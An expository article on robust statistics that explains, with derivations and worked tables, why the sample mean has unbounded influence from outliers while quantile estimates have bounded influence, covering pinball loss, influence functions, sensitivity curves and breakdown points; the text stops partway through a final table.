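# Why quantile estimates resist outliers and the sample mean does not: influence functions for least squares and the τ-th quantile

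## What do the sample mean, least squares and a quantile estimate compute?

The sample mean adds the values and divides by how many there are. A sample quantile marks a position in the ordered list of values. The median, the best-known quantile, has half the values on either side of it. Least squares extends the mean, and quantile regression extends the quantile, to data in which the quantity of interest varies with something else, as wages vary with schooling. All four are estimators, meaning rules that turn a sample into a guess about the population it came from. A single outlier, a value far from the rest, can move the mean by any amount but hardly moves the median. This difference comes from the equation that each estimator solves.

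### Distribution, density and quantile

Let $Y$ be a random quantity, such as the wage of a randomly chosen worker. Its distribution function $F(x) = P(Y \le x)$ is the share of the population at or below $x$, and rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ grows. The density $f(x)$ is the slope of $F$ at $x$, so a narrow interval of width $h$ around $x$ contains a share of about $f(x)\,h$.

The $\tau$-th quantile, $q_\tau$, is the value below which a share $\tau$ of the distribution lies. The median is $q_{0.5}$ and the 90th percentile is $q_{0.9}$. When the distribution function $F$ has jumps, such a value may not exist, so Arellano (2009), in the class notes *Quantile methods*, defines $q_\tau$ as the smallest $r$ for which $F(r) \ge \tau$. In his example, $Y$ takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with probability 0.2 each. Then $F(1) = 0.2$ and $F(2) = 0.4$, so no value has exactly a quarter of the distribution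 at or below it. The 0.25-quantile is 2, the smallest value at which $F$ is at least 0.25. For a sample, the share of observations at or below $x$ replaces $F(x)$.

### Two losses, two conditions

We compute a mean by adding and a quantile by sorting, and both solve a prediction problem. Each is the single number $a$ that predicts $Y$ with the smallest average loss, for some loss (a penalty) that depends on the error $Y - a$.

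If the penalty is the square of the miss, the derivative of the average penalty with respect to $a$ is $-2\,E[Y - a]$. This is zero when $a$ equals the mean. In a sample $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the condition reads

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - a) = 0 .$$

The differences $y_i - a$ are the residuals. At the mean they sum to zero, so the total distance of the points above the mean equals the total distance of the points below it.

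For the quantile the penalty is the pinball loss, which some textbooks call the check or tick function:

$$\rho_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau\,u & u \ge 0 \\ (1-\tau)\,|u| & u < 0 \end{cases} \qquad u = y - a .$$

It charges $\tau$ per unit when the outcome is above the prediction and $1-\tau$ per unit when it is below. At $\tau = 0.5$ it is half the absolute error. To find the best $a$, raise $a$ by a tiny amount $h$. Every outcome above $a$ now costs $\tau h$ less, and a share $1 - F(a)$ of outcomes lies there. Every outcome below costs $(1-\tau)h$ more, and their share is $F(a)$. Per unit of $h$, the average loss changes by

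$$(1-\tau)F(a) - \tau\,(1 - F(a)) = F(a) - \tau ,$$

which is zero exactly when $F(a) = \tau$, that is, at the $\tau$-th quantile. The econometrician Roger Koenker gives a practical reading of this in his textbook *Quantile Regression*. If an underestimate costs three times as much as an overestimate, the best single guess is the 75th percentile.

Arellano also differentiates the average loss a second time. The curvature of the average pinball loss at $a$ is the density $f(a)$, whereas the curvature of the average squared loss is 2 for any data. When the density at the quantile, $f(q_\tau)$, is small, the average pinball loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a slight tilt moves the minimum a long way.

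In a finite sample, the share of points below $a$ changes in steps, so $F(a) = \tau$ usually has no exact solution. The precise condition, in Koenker's form, is that $n\tau$ lies between the number of points strictly below $a$ and the number at or below $a$. If $n\tau$ is not a whole number, exactly one value of $a$ qualifies. If $n\tau$ is a whole number, every value between two neighbouring points qualifies, and we need a convention to choose one. For the median, the usual convention is to average the middle two points. For example, in the NIST statistics handbook page *What are outliers in the data?*, the 45th and 46th of 90 ordered values are 559 and 560, so the median is 559.5.

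Written as a sum, to set beside the mean's equation, the quantile's condition is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\mathbf{1}\{y_i \le a\} - \tau\big) \approx 0 ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. A point at or below $a$ contributes $1-\tau$. A point above contributes $-\tau$, whether it sits just above or a million units away. So the mean's condition uses distances, and the quantile's uses only sides. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, puts the consequence in terms of probability mass: one can move mass around above the median, or around below it, and the median stays put so long as none of the mass crosses over.

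### Five numbers and a sixth

The data 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 sum to 25, so their mean is 5. The residuals are −3, −2, 0, 1 and 4, which sum to zero. The median is also 5, because two points lie strictly below 5, three lie at or below it, and $n\tau = 2.5$ is between those counts.

The 0.75-quantile of the same data is 6, which we can check without sorting by computing the pinball loss. At $a = 6$, only the 9 lies above, and it contributes $0.75 \times 3 = 2.25$. The points below contribute $0.25 \times (4 + 3 + 1) = 2$, so the total is 4.25. The total is 5 at both $a = 5$ and $a = 9$.

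Now add a sixth number.

| Sixth number | Mean | Median | 0.75-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 1000 | 170.8 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 166,670.8 | 5.5 | 9 |

Adding 1000 to the data raises the mean to 170.8, which is far from every number in the sample. At that value, the residuals of the five small numbers, all now below the mean, balance the one large residual of about 829. The median moves to 5.5, the midpoint between 5 and 6. Any sixth number of 6 or more would move it there, because the shift comes from having one more point on the upper side.

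The 0.75-quantile moves further, from 6 to 9, and also stops there, because the next point up is 3 units away. A quantile near the end of a small sample isn't protected in this way. For example, the 0.9-quantile of these six numbers is the largest of them, which is the outlier.

The mean and median of the original five numbers are equal, but in a skewed distribution they differ, so switching from one to the other to escape outliers also changes the quantity being estimated. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, illustrates this with 100,000 simulated daily values of a volatile asset, each the square of a normal variable whose variance changed from day to day. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew each day's variance and issued the true mean. Another, the "pessimist", issued 0.05 every day. The statistician had a much lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61,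 but the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. This happened because the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median of this distribution is only 0.455 times the mean. A forecaster who issued each day's median had an average absolute error of 0.86.

### Adding predictors

Suppose we fit a line $a + b x$ to outcomes $y_i$ with predictors $x_i$. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Quantile regression picks the line with the smallest sum of pinball losses and estimates the $\tau$-th conditional quantile, the value below which a share $\tau$ of outcomes lies among cases with a given $x$. With no predictor, OLS returns the sample mean and quantile regression returns the $\tau$-th sample quantile.

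The route through a loss function matters here because sorting is no help once every observation has its own $x$. Minimising a loss still works. With $r_i = y_i - a - b x_i$ for the residuals, OLS solves

$$\sum r_i = 0, \qquad \sum x_i r_i = 0 ,$$

and quantile regression solves, up to a small discrepancy from the few points lying exactly on the line,

$$\sum \big(\mathbf{1}\{r_i < 0\} - \tau\big) \approx 0, \qquad \sum x_i \big(\mathbf{1}\{r_i < 0\} - \tau\big) \approx 0 .$$

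The size of the residual again drops out, but the size of $x_i$ remains, so leverage points, those with extreme predictor values, need separate treatment.

Fitting lines by minimising absolute errors is older than least squares, which Legendre published in 1805. In the mid-18th century Roger Boscovich tried to estimate how much the Earth flattens towards the poles from five measurements of the length of one degree of latitude, taken from Quito on the equator to Lapland. According to Koenker, his second attempt minimised the sum of absolute errors on condition that the errors summed to zero. Laplace studied the method, and Edgeworth dropped the condition in 1888, having already argued that the case for the mean as the best estimator depended on the data coming from a single normal distribution. The computation was awkward, and the method was little used until the 1950s, when researchers recognised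 it as a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers handle well. *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) extended the method from the median to every other quantile.

Boscovich's five data points form ten pairs, each of which defines a line. Koenker points out that the OLS slope is a weighted average of all ten slopes, with the most weight on pairs whose predictor values are far apart. Quantile regression instead selects individual lines, and it uses only four of the ten as $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1. For $\tau$ between 0.21 and 0.48, it returns the line through Quito and Paris, which has Rome below it and Lapland and the Cape of Good Hope above it. Raising Lapland's measurement further would change the OLS line but not this fit.

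### Where outliers come from

NIST defines an outlier as an observation that lies an abnormal distance from the other values in a random sample, and acknowledges that the analyst must decide what counts as abnormal. Its rule of thumb flags any point that is below the 25th percentile or above the 75th by more than 1.5 times the distance between them. In NIST's sample of 90 values, the upper limit is 1211 and the rule flags one point, 1441.

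Such a rule finds distant points but doesn't explain why they are distant, and there are at least three possible reasons. One is a recording error, such as a sensor failure or someone typing 60 for 6.0. The number then describes nothing in the population, and the ideal remedy is to correct it. Another is a real but one-off event, which the University of Exeter course notes *Resistant statistics* call a "genuine freak event". The number is then accurate, and whether it belongs in the analysis depends on whether anything like it could happen again.

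The remaining possibility is that nothing unusual has happened at all, because the population produces distant values as a matter of course. *Outliers and The Ostensibly Heavy Tails* (2018) argues that if distant observations keep appearing when one repeats the experiment, it is misleading to call them errors. A distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of a value beyond $x$ shrinks roughly like a power of $x$:

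$$P(|Y| > x) \approx C\,x^{-\alpha} \quad \text{for large } x .$$

$\alpha$ is the tail index, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. Some authors use a looser definition of heavy tails that includes the lognormal distribution, whose tail shrinks faster than any power. The variance is infinite when $\alpha$ is below 2, and the mean is infinite when $\alpha$ is 1 or less (*Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances*, 2026). Quantiles exist even when the mean is infinite, since $F$ still reaches every level $\tau$.

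*Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) estimates a tail index of 2.69 for daily losses on the S&P 500 share index from the 50 largest losses, and 2.85 from the largest 500. With an index of 2.7, doubling the size of a loss makes it about 6.5 times rarer. Under a normal distribution, values more than six standard deviations above the mean are about 1.4 million times rarer than values more than three above it. *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026) notes that a million normal draws will probably include none more than five standard deviations above the mean. An analyst who assumes normality will therefore mistake genuine large losses for errors.

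An observation's effect on an estimate depends only on its value and the rest of the data. A value of 1000 enters the mean's estimating equation as 1000 whether it came from a misplaced decimal point or a heavy-tailed distribution, and it enters the median's as one more point above the estimate. The influence function measures the observation's effect on the estimate.

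## How does an influence function measure the effect of one bad point?

Adding the value 1000 to the sample 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 moved its mean by about 166 and its median by 0.5. With five hundred numbers instead of five, both shifts would have been much smaller. An influence function removes the dependence on sample size and gives the effect of a bad point at every possible position. To define it, we write the estimator as a function of a whole distribution and the bad point as a small change to that distribution.

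### The estimator as a rule, the bad point as a mixture

Estimators such as the mean, the median and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) can be applied to a whole population as well as to a sample. A sample also defines a distribution, which puts probability $1/n$ on each of its $n$ observations. So let $T(F)$ be the value that a rule $T$ returns for a distribution $F$. If $T$ is the mean and $F$ is the population's distribution, then $T(F)$ is the population mean, and applying $T$ to the sample's distribution gives the sample mean. Statisticians call such a rule a statistical functional. Nagy (2025) points out in *Robust Statistical Methods* that this notation keeps the values in a sample but discards their order, so it doesn't suit time series.

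Now let $\delta_y$ be the distribution that puts all its probability on the single value $y$. The contaminated distribution is

$$F_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_y .$$

We can draw from it by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$, recording $y$ on heads and drawing from $F$ on tails. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about one observation in a hundred equals $y$. Huber built a theory on mixtures of this kind in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964). In his main model, $F$ is normal and the bad observations come from an unknown distribution $H$ instead of a single point.

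### The definition

The influence function of $T$ at $F$ is

$$IF(y) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T(F_\varepsilon) - T(F)}{\varepsilon} .$$

The influence function is a derivative. We move a small amount of the distribution's probability to the point $y$, see how far the estimate moves, and divide by the amount of probability moved. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in his 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describes the influence curve as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator viewed as functional".

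The variance makes a good first example because we can work out everything exactly. Suppose $F$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Mixing in a share $\varepsilon$ at $y$ gives a variance of

$$(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(y-\mu)^2 ,$$

where the first term is the spread within the genuine data and the second comes from the gap between the genuine data and the bad point. Subtract $\sigma^2$, divide by $\varepsilon$, let $\varepsilon$ go to zero, and the result is

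$$IF(y) = (y-\mu)^2 - \sigma^2 .$$

The sign of the influence function shows which way a bad point moves the estimate. For example, a bad point more than one standard deviation from the mean raises the variance, and a closer one lowers it by making the data more concentrated.

The size is a rate, in the units of the estimate per unit of contaminated share. At five standard deviations from the mean, the influence on the variance is $24\sigma^2$. That doesn't mean that one bad point multiplies the variance by 25. To get a shift, we multiply the influence by the share of bad data:

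$$T(F_\varepsilon) - T(F) \approx \varepsilon \cdot IF(y) .$$

If 1% of the data sits five standard deviations out, the predicted rise in the variance is $0.24\sigma^2$. The exact formula gives $0.2375\sigma^2$.

When the bad data lie in several places, the approximate shift is $\varepsilon$ times the average influence over those places, so the effects of bad points on opposite sides can partly cancel. The average influence over $F$ is zero, because replacing part of $F$ with more of $F$ leaves the estimate unchanged. In large samples, under suitable conditions, the variance of the estimate is about the average squared influence over $F$ divided by $n$.

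### The version for a sample

Around 1970 the statistician John Tukey proposed the sensitivity curve, a version of the influence function that needs no population. *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002) describes computing it by adding one made-up observation $y$ to a sample of $n-1$, recomputing the estimate, and multiplying the change by $n$.

$$SC(y) = n\,\big[\,T_n(x_1,\dots,x_{n-1},y) - T_{n-1}(x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})\,\big]$$

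The added point makes up $1/n$ of the new sample, so multiplying by $n$ is the same as dividing by $\varepsilon = 1/n$. The sensitivity curve is therefore the ratio in Hampel's definition, with the original sample in place of $F$ and without the limit. Adding a point to the five numbers 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 gives $n = 6$.

| Added value $y$ | Curve for the mean | Curve for the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −6 |
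| 3 | −2 | −6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 1000 | 995 | 3 |

The median's curve is flat below 3 and above 6. It's lopsided because the nearest point below 5 is 2 units away, while the nearest point above it is only 1 unit away. With a different sample, the curve would flatten at different levels. The influence function depends on a property of the population instead of the spacing in one sample.

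Tukey's curve developed from his older jackknife, which leaves out each observation in turn instead of adding one. According to Huber, the curve appeared in the mimeographed 1970 draft of Tukey's book *Exploratory Data Analysis* but not in the 1977 printed version. By then Tukey preferred to reason about the data in hand rather than a hypothetical population behind it.

### Gross errors, rounding and breakdown

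It's often handy to have one number instead of a curve. The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value that the influence function takes over all positions of the bad point:

$$\gamma^* = \sup_y |IF(y)| .$$

For the variance, $\gamma^*$ is infinite, since $(y-\mu)^2$ has no upper limit. When $\gamma^*$ is finite, a small share $\varepsilon$ of bad data can shift the estimate by at most about $\varepsilon\gamma^*$, wherever the bad data lie. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, derives this from the averaging rule above. The average influence over any set of bad points can't exceed the largest influence at a single point, and putting all the bad data at that point attains this limit. Hampel calls an estimator with a finite $\gamma^*$ B-robust, where the B stands for bias.

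Local-shift sensitivity measures a different kind of error, in which a value is slightly wrong instead of wildly wrong. It is the steepest slope of the influence function between any two positions:

$$\lambda^* = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{|IF(y) - IF(x)|}{|y - x|} .$$

An estimator that resists gross errors can still be sensitive to small changes in a value. In the sample of five, the median's curve climbs by 3 for each unit between 3 and 6, and the mean's by 1, so changing the added value from 5 to 5.1 moves the median three times as far as the mean. This sensitivity matters when someone rounds the data. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, lists rounding as the least harmful of the usual departures from a model, but says it may cause "slight inconveniences" with the median.

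The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. One bad value is enough for the mean of $n$ values, so its breakdown point is $1/n$, which goes to zero as the sample grows. For the median of five values, it takes three bad values, because with two, however extreme, the middle value still lies within the range of the good ones. In large samples the median's breakdown point is one half, the highest possible for any estimator that shifts by $c$ when we add $c$ to every value. Some definitions, including Loh's, use the largest share that cannot push the estimate arbitrarily far, which is smaller by one observation.

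### A tangent and a cliff

Suppose we plot the largest shift that bad data can cause against the share of bad data. The curve starts at zero, and the influence function gives its tangent line there. The slope of that line is the gross-error sensitivity. The breakdown point is the share of bad data at which the curve first goes to infinity. We can't work out either quantity from the other. Hampel and three co-authors draw this curve in their textbook on influence functions, on a page that Loh reproduces.

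We can draw the curve exactly for the median of standard normal data. The worst contamination puts all the bad data far out on one side, say above. The median $b$ of the mixture must then have half of the total probability below it, and all of that half must come from the good data:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(b) = \tfrac12 ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The gross-error sensitivity here is about 1.25, a figure whose derivation comes in the next section. Shifts are in standard deviations.

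| Share of bad data | Largest shift of the median | Tangent: share × 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| 12.5% | 0.180 | 0.157 |
| 25% | 0.431 | 0.313 |
| 45% | 1.335 | 0.564 |

At 50% the equation requires $\Phi(b) = 1$, which no finite $b$ satisfies, but the tangent line still gives 0.63.

Hampel's textbook gives a rule of thumb that, for simple estimators of a distribution's centre, the tangent tends to be quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and is still usable up to half of it. For the median, the tangent is too low by 13% at the first limit (12.5% contamination) and by 27% at the second (25%), so "quite accurate" slightly overstates it.

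Hampel collected estimates of the share of bad data in several fields. A spot check of medical data in a clinic found 8–12% gross errors, and a comparison of seismogram readings from different stations found 5% certain and 2% suspected errors. He concluded that 5–10% wrong values seem to be normal. These figures are more than fifty years old, and automatic recording has changed the kinds of errors that occur. If they are still roughly right, the tangent works well for the median but poorly for an estimator with a low breakdown point. For example, a trimmed mean that discards the top and bottom 5% of values before averaging has a breakdown point of 5%, so by the rule of thumb its tangent is reliable only up to 1.25% bad data.

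The breakdown point concerns only unlimited shifts in an estimate. An estimate that bad data can move by ten standard deviations, but no further, hasn't broken down. Loh calls the breakdown point a very rough notion that has nothing to do with the distribution. Huber, whose 1983 paper with David Donoho helped to popularise breakdown points, came to think that some people had exaggerated their importance. He considered it as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% as to use a procedure with one below 5% without thinking.

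### The general formula

The limit in the definition has a simple solution for M-estimators, a large family that includes the mean and the median. Huber's 1964 paper introduced and named these estimators, which choose $T$ to minimise a sum of penalties $\rho(x_i - T)$, where $\rho$ can be almost any function of the error. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls that article the founding paper of the "stability theory of statistical procedures".

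Let $\psi$ be the derivative of $\rho$. At the minimum, the average of $\psi(Y - T)$ is zero. Write

$$\lambda(t) = E_F[\psi(Y - t)]$$

for that average as a function of a trial value $t$, so that $\lambda(T) = 0$ at the estimate $T = T(F)$. Under contamination, a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the average comes from $F$ and a share $\varepsilon$ from the point $y$. The new estimate $T + \Delta$ therefore solves

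$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\lambda(T+\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\psi(y - T - \Delta) = 0 .$$

For small $\varepsilon$ the shift $\Delta$ is small too. We can replace $\lambda(T+\Delta)$ by $\lambda'(T)\,\Delta$, because $\lambda(T)$ is zero, and $\psi(y-T-\Delta)$ by $\psi(y-T)$. The leading terms are

$$\lambda'(T)\,\Delta + \varepsilon\,\psi(y-T) \approx 0 ,$$

and solving for $\Delta/\varepsilon$ gives

$$IF(y) = \frac{\psi(y-T)}{-\lambda'(T)} .$$

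The numerator is what the bad point adds to the estimating equation. The denominator is the rate at which the average falls as $t$ rises. If the average falls steeply, a small change in the estimate restores the balance, but if it is nearly flat, the estimate has to move a long way. Multiplying $\psi$ by a constant doesn't change the estimate, and it doesn't change the influence either, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally.

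When $\psi$ is smooth, the denominator equals the average of $\psi'(Y-T)$, which is the form many textbooks print. That form fails for the pinball loss, whose $\psi$ jumps from $-(1-\tau)$ to $\tau$ at zero and is flat everywhere else, so $\psi'$ is zero wherever it exists. The average $\lambda$ is still smooth when the data have a density, because averaging over $Y$ smooths out the jump. Quantiles therefore need the form with $\lambda'$.

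### The shape of ψ

The bad point's position $y$ appears only in the numerator, so as a function of $y$ the influence is $\psi$, shifted to the estimate and rescaled. If the denominator isn't zero, the influence is bounded exactly when $\psi$ is. For the squared loss, $\psi$ is proportional to the error and grows without bound, while for the pinball loss it takes only two values.

Huber's estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. Its $\psi$ equals the error up to a cutoff $k$ and stays at $k$ or $-k$ beyond it. For standard normal data and $k = 1.5$, the denominator of the influence function is the share of data within 1.5 of the centre, about 0.866. The influence therefore rises linearly with the error and levels off at $1.5/0.866 \approx 1.73$. If 5% of the data are bad points far out on one side, the predicted shift is 0.087 standard deviations, compared with 0.091 from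 solving the contaminated equation directly.

With $k = 10$ instead, the gross-error sensitivity is about 10, and the same 5% of bad data moves the estimate by about 0.53 standard deviations. Yet both estimators have a breakdown point of one half, so breakdown alone does not distinguish them. Bad data far above the centre contribute at most $\varepsilon k$ to the equation, and the good data can contribute as much as $-(1-\varepsilon)k$, so a finite solution exists for any cutoff $k$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

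Hampel went further and let $\psi$ return to zero. In one version it rises in a straight line up to 2.5 units, stays constant up to 4.5, and then declines to zero at 9.5, where the unit is the median distance of the data from their median. Points beyond 9.5 units, the rejection point, have no influence. However, the estimating equation now has spurious solutions. A trial value a million units from all the data makes every $\psi(x_i - t)$ zero, and so solves the equation. The analyst therefore has to begin the search near the bulk of the data, for instance at the median.

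## Why is the mean's influence unlimited and a quantile's limited?

The influence function of an M-estimator is proportional to $\psi$, which is the error itself for the mean and one of two constants for a quantile. An outlier's influence on the mean therefore grows with its error without limit, while its influence on a quantile is bounded. Working from the definition takes a few more lines but gives the exact shift for any share of bad data, which the influence function only approximates.

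### The mean

The mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the means of its parts. If $F$ has mean $\mu$ and we move a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability to $y$, the new mean is

$$T(F_\varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon y = \mu + \varepsilon\,(y-\mu) .$$

Subtracting $\mu$ and dividing by $\varepsilon$ leaves

$$IF(y) = y - \mu .$$

For the mean, a share $\varepsilon$ of bad data at $y$ shifts the estimate by exactly $\varepsilon \cdot IF(y) = \varepsilon(y - \mu)$, whether that share is 1% or 40%, because $\varepsilon$ cancels before we take any limit. For most other estimators, $\varepsilon \cdot IF(y)$ is only an approximation. The mean's shift grows without limit as $y$ moves away from $\mu$. With 1% bad data, every extra 100 units of distance moves the estimate by 1 more unit. OLS with no predictors has the same influence function. With predictors, the influence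 also depends on the bad point's predictor values.

The same thing happens in a sample. Deleting $x_j$ from $n$ observations with mean $\bar{x}$ moves the mean by exactly $(\bar{x} - x_j)/(n-1)$. The blog post *What we talk about when we talk about influence functions* (2025) uses this as its easy case. Multiplying the effect of including $x_j$ by $n-1$ gives $x_j - \bar{x}$, the influence function evaluated at the sample.

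Bad data spread over a whole distribution can do more damage than bad data at a single point. Nagy points out that if the contaminating distribution has no mean, the mixture has no mean either, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

An unlimited influence function means that a single point could move the estimate arbitrarily far, but the points in a particular data set may all have little effect. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) distinguishes two tests. The first changes a single data point by an arbitrarily large amount, and OLS fails it. The second drops a small share of the observed data and checks whether the conclusion changes. OLS can pass this test if overturning the conclusion requires a change in the estimate that is large relative to the noise.

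### The quantile

Suppose that $F$ has a positive, continuous density near $q_\tau$, and that $y$ is not exactly $q_\tau$. At any value $a$, the mixture has a share $(1-\varepsilon)F(a)$ of good data at or below $a$, plus the whole bad share $\varepsilon$ if $y \le a$. The contaminated quantile $q$ therefore solves

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,F(q) + \varepsilon\,\mathbf{1}\{y \le q\} = \tau .$$

Here $q$ depends on $\varepsilon$, so write $q'$ for its derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ and differentiate both sides. The right side is constant. The first term on the left gives $-F(q) + (1-\varepsilon) f(q)\,q'$ by the product rule. The second gives just $\mathbf{1}\{y \le q\}$, because when $\varepsilon$ is small enough $q$ stays on the same side of $y$ and the indicator doesn't change. So

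$$-F(q) + (1-\varepsilon)\, f(q)\, q' + \mathbf{1}\{y \le q\} = 0 .$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ we have $q = q_\tau$ and $F(q_\tau) = \tau$, which leaves $f(q_\tau)\,q' = \tau - \mathbf{1}\{y \le q_\tau\}$. The influence function is $q'$ at $\varepsilon = 0$:

$$IF(y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\tau}{f(q_\tau)} & y > q_\tau \\[2ex] -\dfrac{1-\tau}{f(q_\tau)} & y < q_\tau . \end{cases}$$

Alaa, Hussain and Sontag (*Conformalized Unconditional Quantile Regression*, 2023) use the same derivation, explicitly assuming that $F(q_\tau) = \tau$, which rules out distributions where $F$ jumps past $\tau$. The general formula for M-estimators gives the same result. For the pinball loss, $\lambda(t) = \tau - F(t)$, which falls at the rate $f(t)$.

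### Counting the points to pass

A sample of 1,000 observations shows where each part of the formula comes from. Suppose 900 lie below the 0.9-quantile and 100 above, and 10 observations picked at random are then replaced with enormous values. On average, 9 of the 10 came from below the quantile and 1 from above, so 891 observations remain below it and 109 are now above. The quantile must move up past 9 observations to have 900 below it again.

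If the accident had produced hugely negative values instead, 901 observations would lie below and 99 above, and the quantile would move down past 1 observation. The median would move past 5 observations in either direction. Dividing these counts by the 10 replaced observations gives the numerators $\tau$ and $1-\tau$.

Moving the 10 bad values from 5 to 5 million changes neither count, but it would change the mean by about 50,000.

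The density converts a number of observations into a distance. If the data are standard normal, the density at the 0.9-quantile is 0.1755, so neighbouring observations there are on average about $1/(1000 \times 0.1755) = 0.0057$ apart. Nine such steps shift the quantile by 0.051. At the median the density is 0.399 and the average spacing is 0.0025, so five steps shift the median by 0.0125. The density appears in the denominator because a quantile has to move further to pass the same number of observations where the data are sparse.

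The density also keeps the units right. If we record wages in cents instead of dollars, the density at any given wage falls by a factor of 100 and the influence rises by the same factor. More generally, Arellano notes that quantiles carry over through any increasing transformation, so the 0.9-quantile of log wages is the log of the 0.9-quantile of wages. Taking logs pulls in the largest wages but leaves every observation on the same side of the quantile. Expectations don't carry over in this way.

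A quantile's influence takes only two values, and economists use this in a method called unconditional quantile regression. They regress the quantile's influence function on predictors to learn how a change in union membership, for example, would alter a given quantile of wages across the whole population. Alaa and colleagues observe that this needs only one density estimate and a model that predicts whether $y$ lies at or below the quantile.

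### The cap

The gross-error sensitivity is the larger of the two levels in absolute value:

$$\gamma^* = \frac{\max(\tau,\,1-\tau)}{f(q_\tau)} .$$

Some papers give a larger figure, $1/f(q_\tau)$. For example, Park, Oh and Lim (2024), in *Combined Quantile Forecasting for High-Dimensional Non-Gaussian Data*, argue for forecasting with quantiles by contrasting the unlimited influence of OLS with a quantile influence equal to the sign of $y - q_\tau$ divided by $f(q_\tau)$. This expression is wrong, because the influence must average to zero over $F$. A share $1-\tau$ of the data lies above the quantile and $\tau$ below, so their version averages $(1-2\tau)/f(q_\tau)$, which is zero only for the median. Even for the median, their expression is twice the true size.

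At $\tau = 0.9$, Park and colleagues' version overstates the effect of a low outlier by a factor of ten. The correct levels do average to zero, since $(1-\tau)\cdot\tau - \tau\cdot(1-\tau) = 0$. Their conclusion still holds because $1/f(q_\tau)$ is a valid upper limit, though it is twice the exact limit at the median and close to it for extreme quantiles. It also equals the size of the jump between the two levels.

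### Standard normal data

For the standard normal distribution, the influence of a point $y$ on the mean is $y$, which is unbounded. The density at the median is $f(0) = 0.3989$, so a point above the median has influence $0.5/0.3989 = 1.25$ on it and a point below has influence $-1.25$. The 0.9-quantile is 1.28 and the density there is 0.1755, so a point above it has influence $0.9/0.1755 = 5.13$ and a point below it has influence $-0.1/0.1755 = -0.57$.

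The table shows the exact shifts when 1% of the data sits at a single position.

| Position of the bad 1% | Mean | Median | 0.9-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −1.00 | −0.013 | −0.006 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.013 | −0.006 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.013 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.013 | 0.054 |
| 10,000 | 100.00 | 0.013 | 0.054 |

When the bad data are at 100, they move the mean by one standard deviation, which is nearly 80 times as far as they move the median and about 19 times as far as they move the 0.9-quantile.

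A quantile's limited influence protects it against distant bad points, but some nearby ones move it more than they move the mean. A bad point within 1.25 standard deviations of the centre moves the median more than it moves the mean, and one just above the 0.9-quantile moves that quantile about four times as far as it moves the mean. A bad point above the 0.9-quantile moves that quantile less than it moves the mean only if it is more than about 5 standard deviations above the centre. The larger response to nearby points grows for quantiles further out in the tail, where the density is lower.

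Outliers on opposite sides can cancel in the mean and the median but still shift other quantiles. If 0.5% of the data is at 100 and 0.5% at −100, the mean and the median stay at zero, but the 0.9-quantile rises by about 0.023, because a high outlier raises it nine times as much as a low one lowers it.

No estimator of the centre has a lower gross-error sensitivity than the median, which Hampel describes as the estimator least affected by single gross errors. For standard normal data, the gross-error sensitivity of Huber's estimator falls from 1.73 at a cutoff of $k = 1.5$ to 1.31 at $k = 0.5$. As $k$ shrinks to zero, the estimator becomes the median and its sensitivity approaches the median's value of 1.25.

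### The exact shift

Solving the contaminated equation without differentiating it gives the quantile for any share $\varepsilon$ smaller than both $\tau$ and $1-\tau$. For bad data far above, the equation used earlier for the median carries over with $\tau$ in place of one half, so $(1-\varepsilon)F(q) = \tau$. If the bad data lie far below, they supply $\varepsilon$ of the share $\tau$ and the good data supply the rest. The two solutions are

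$$U = F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tau}{1-\varepsilon}\right), \qquad L = F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tau-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right) .$$

The contaminated quantile is $U$ when $y$ is above $U$, $L$ when $y$ is below $L$, and $y$ itself when $y$ is between them. So the quantile stays in the interval $[L, U]$ wherever the bad data lie.

For the median of a symmetric distribution centred at zero, $L = -U$. The lower limit printed in Nagy's notes for normal data is too close to zero. With half the data bad, it would be −0.43, but the median can fall without limit.

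Here are the exact shifts of the 0.9-quantile of standard normal data, with the linear approximation $\varepsilon \cdot IF(y)$ beside them.

| Bad share | Far above: exact | Far above: linear | Far below: exact | Far below: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.054 | 0.051 | −0.0057 | −0.0057 |
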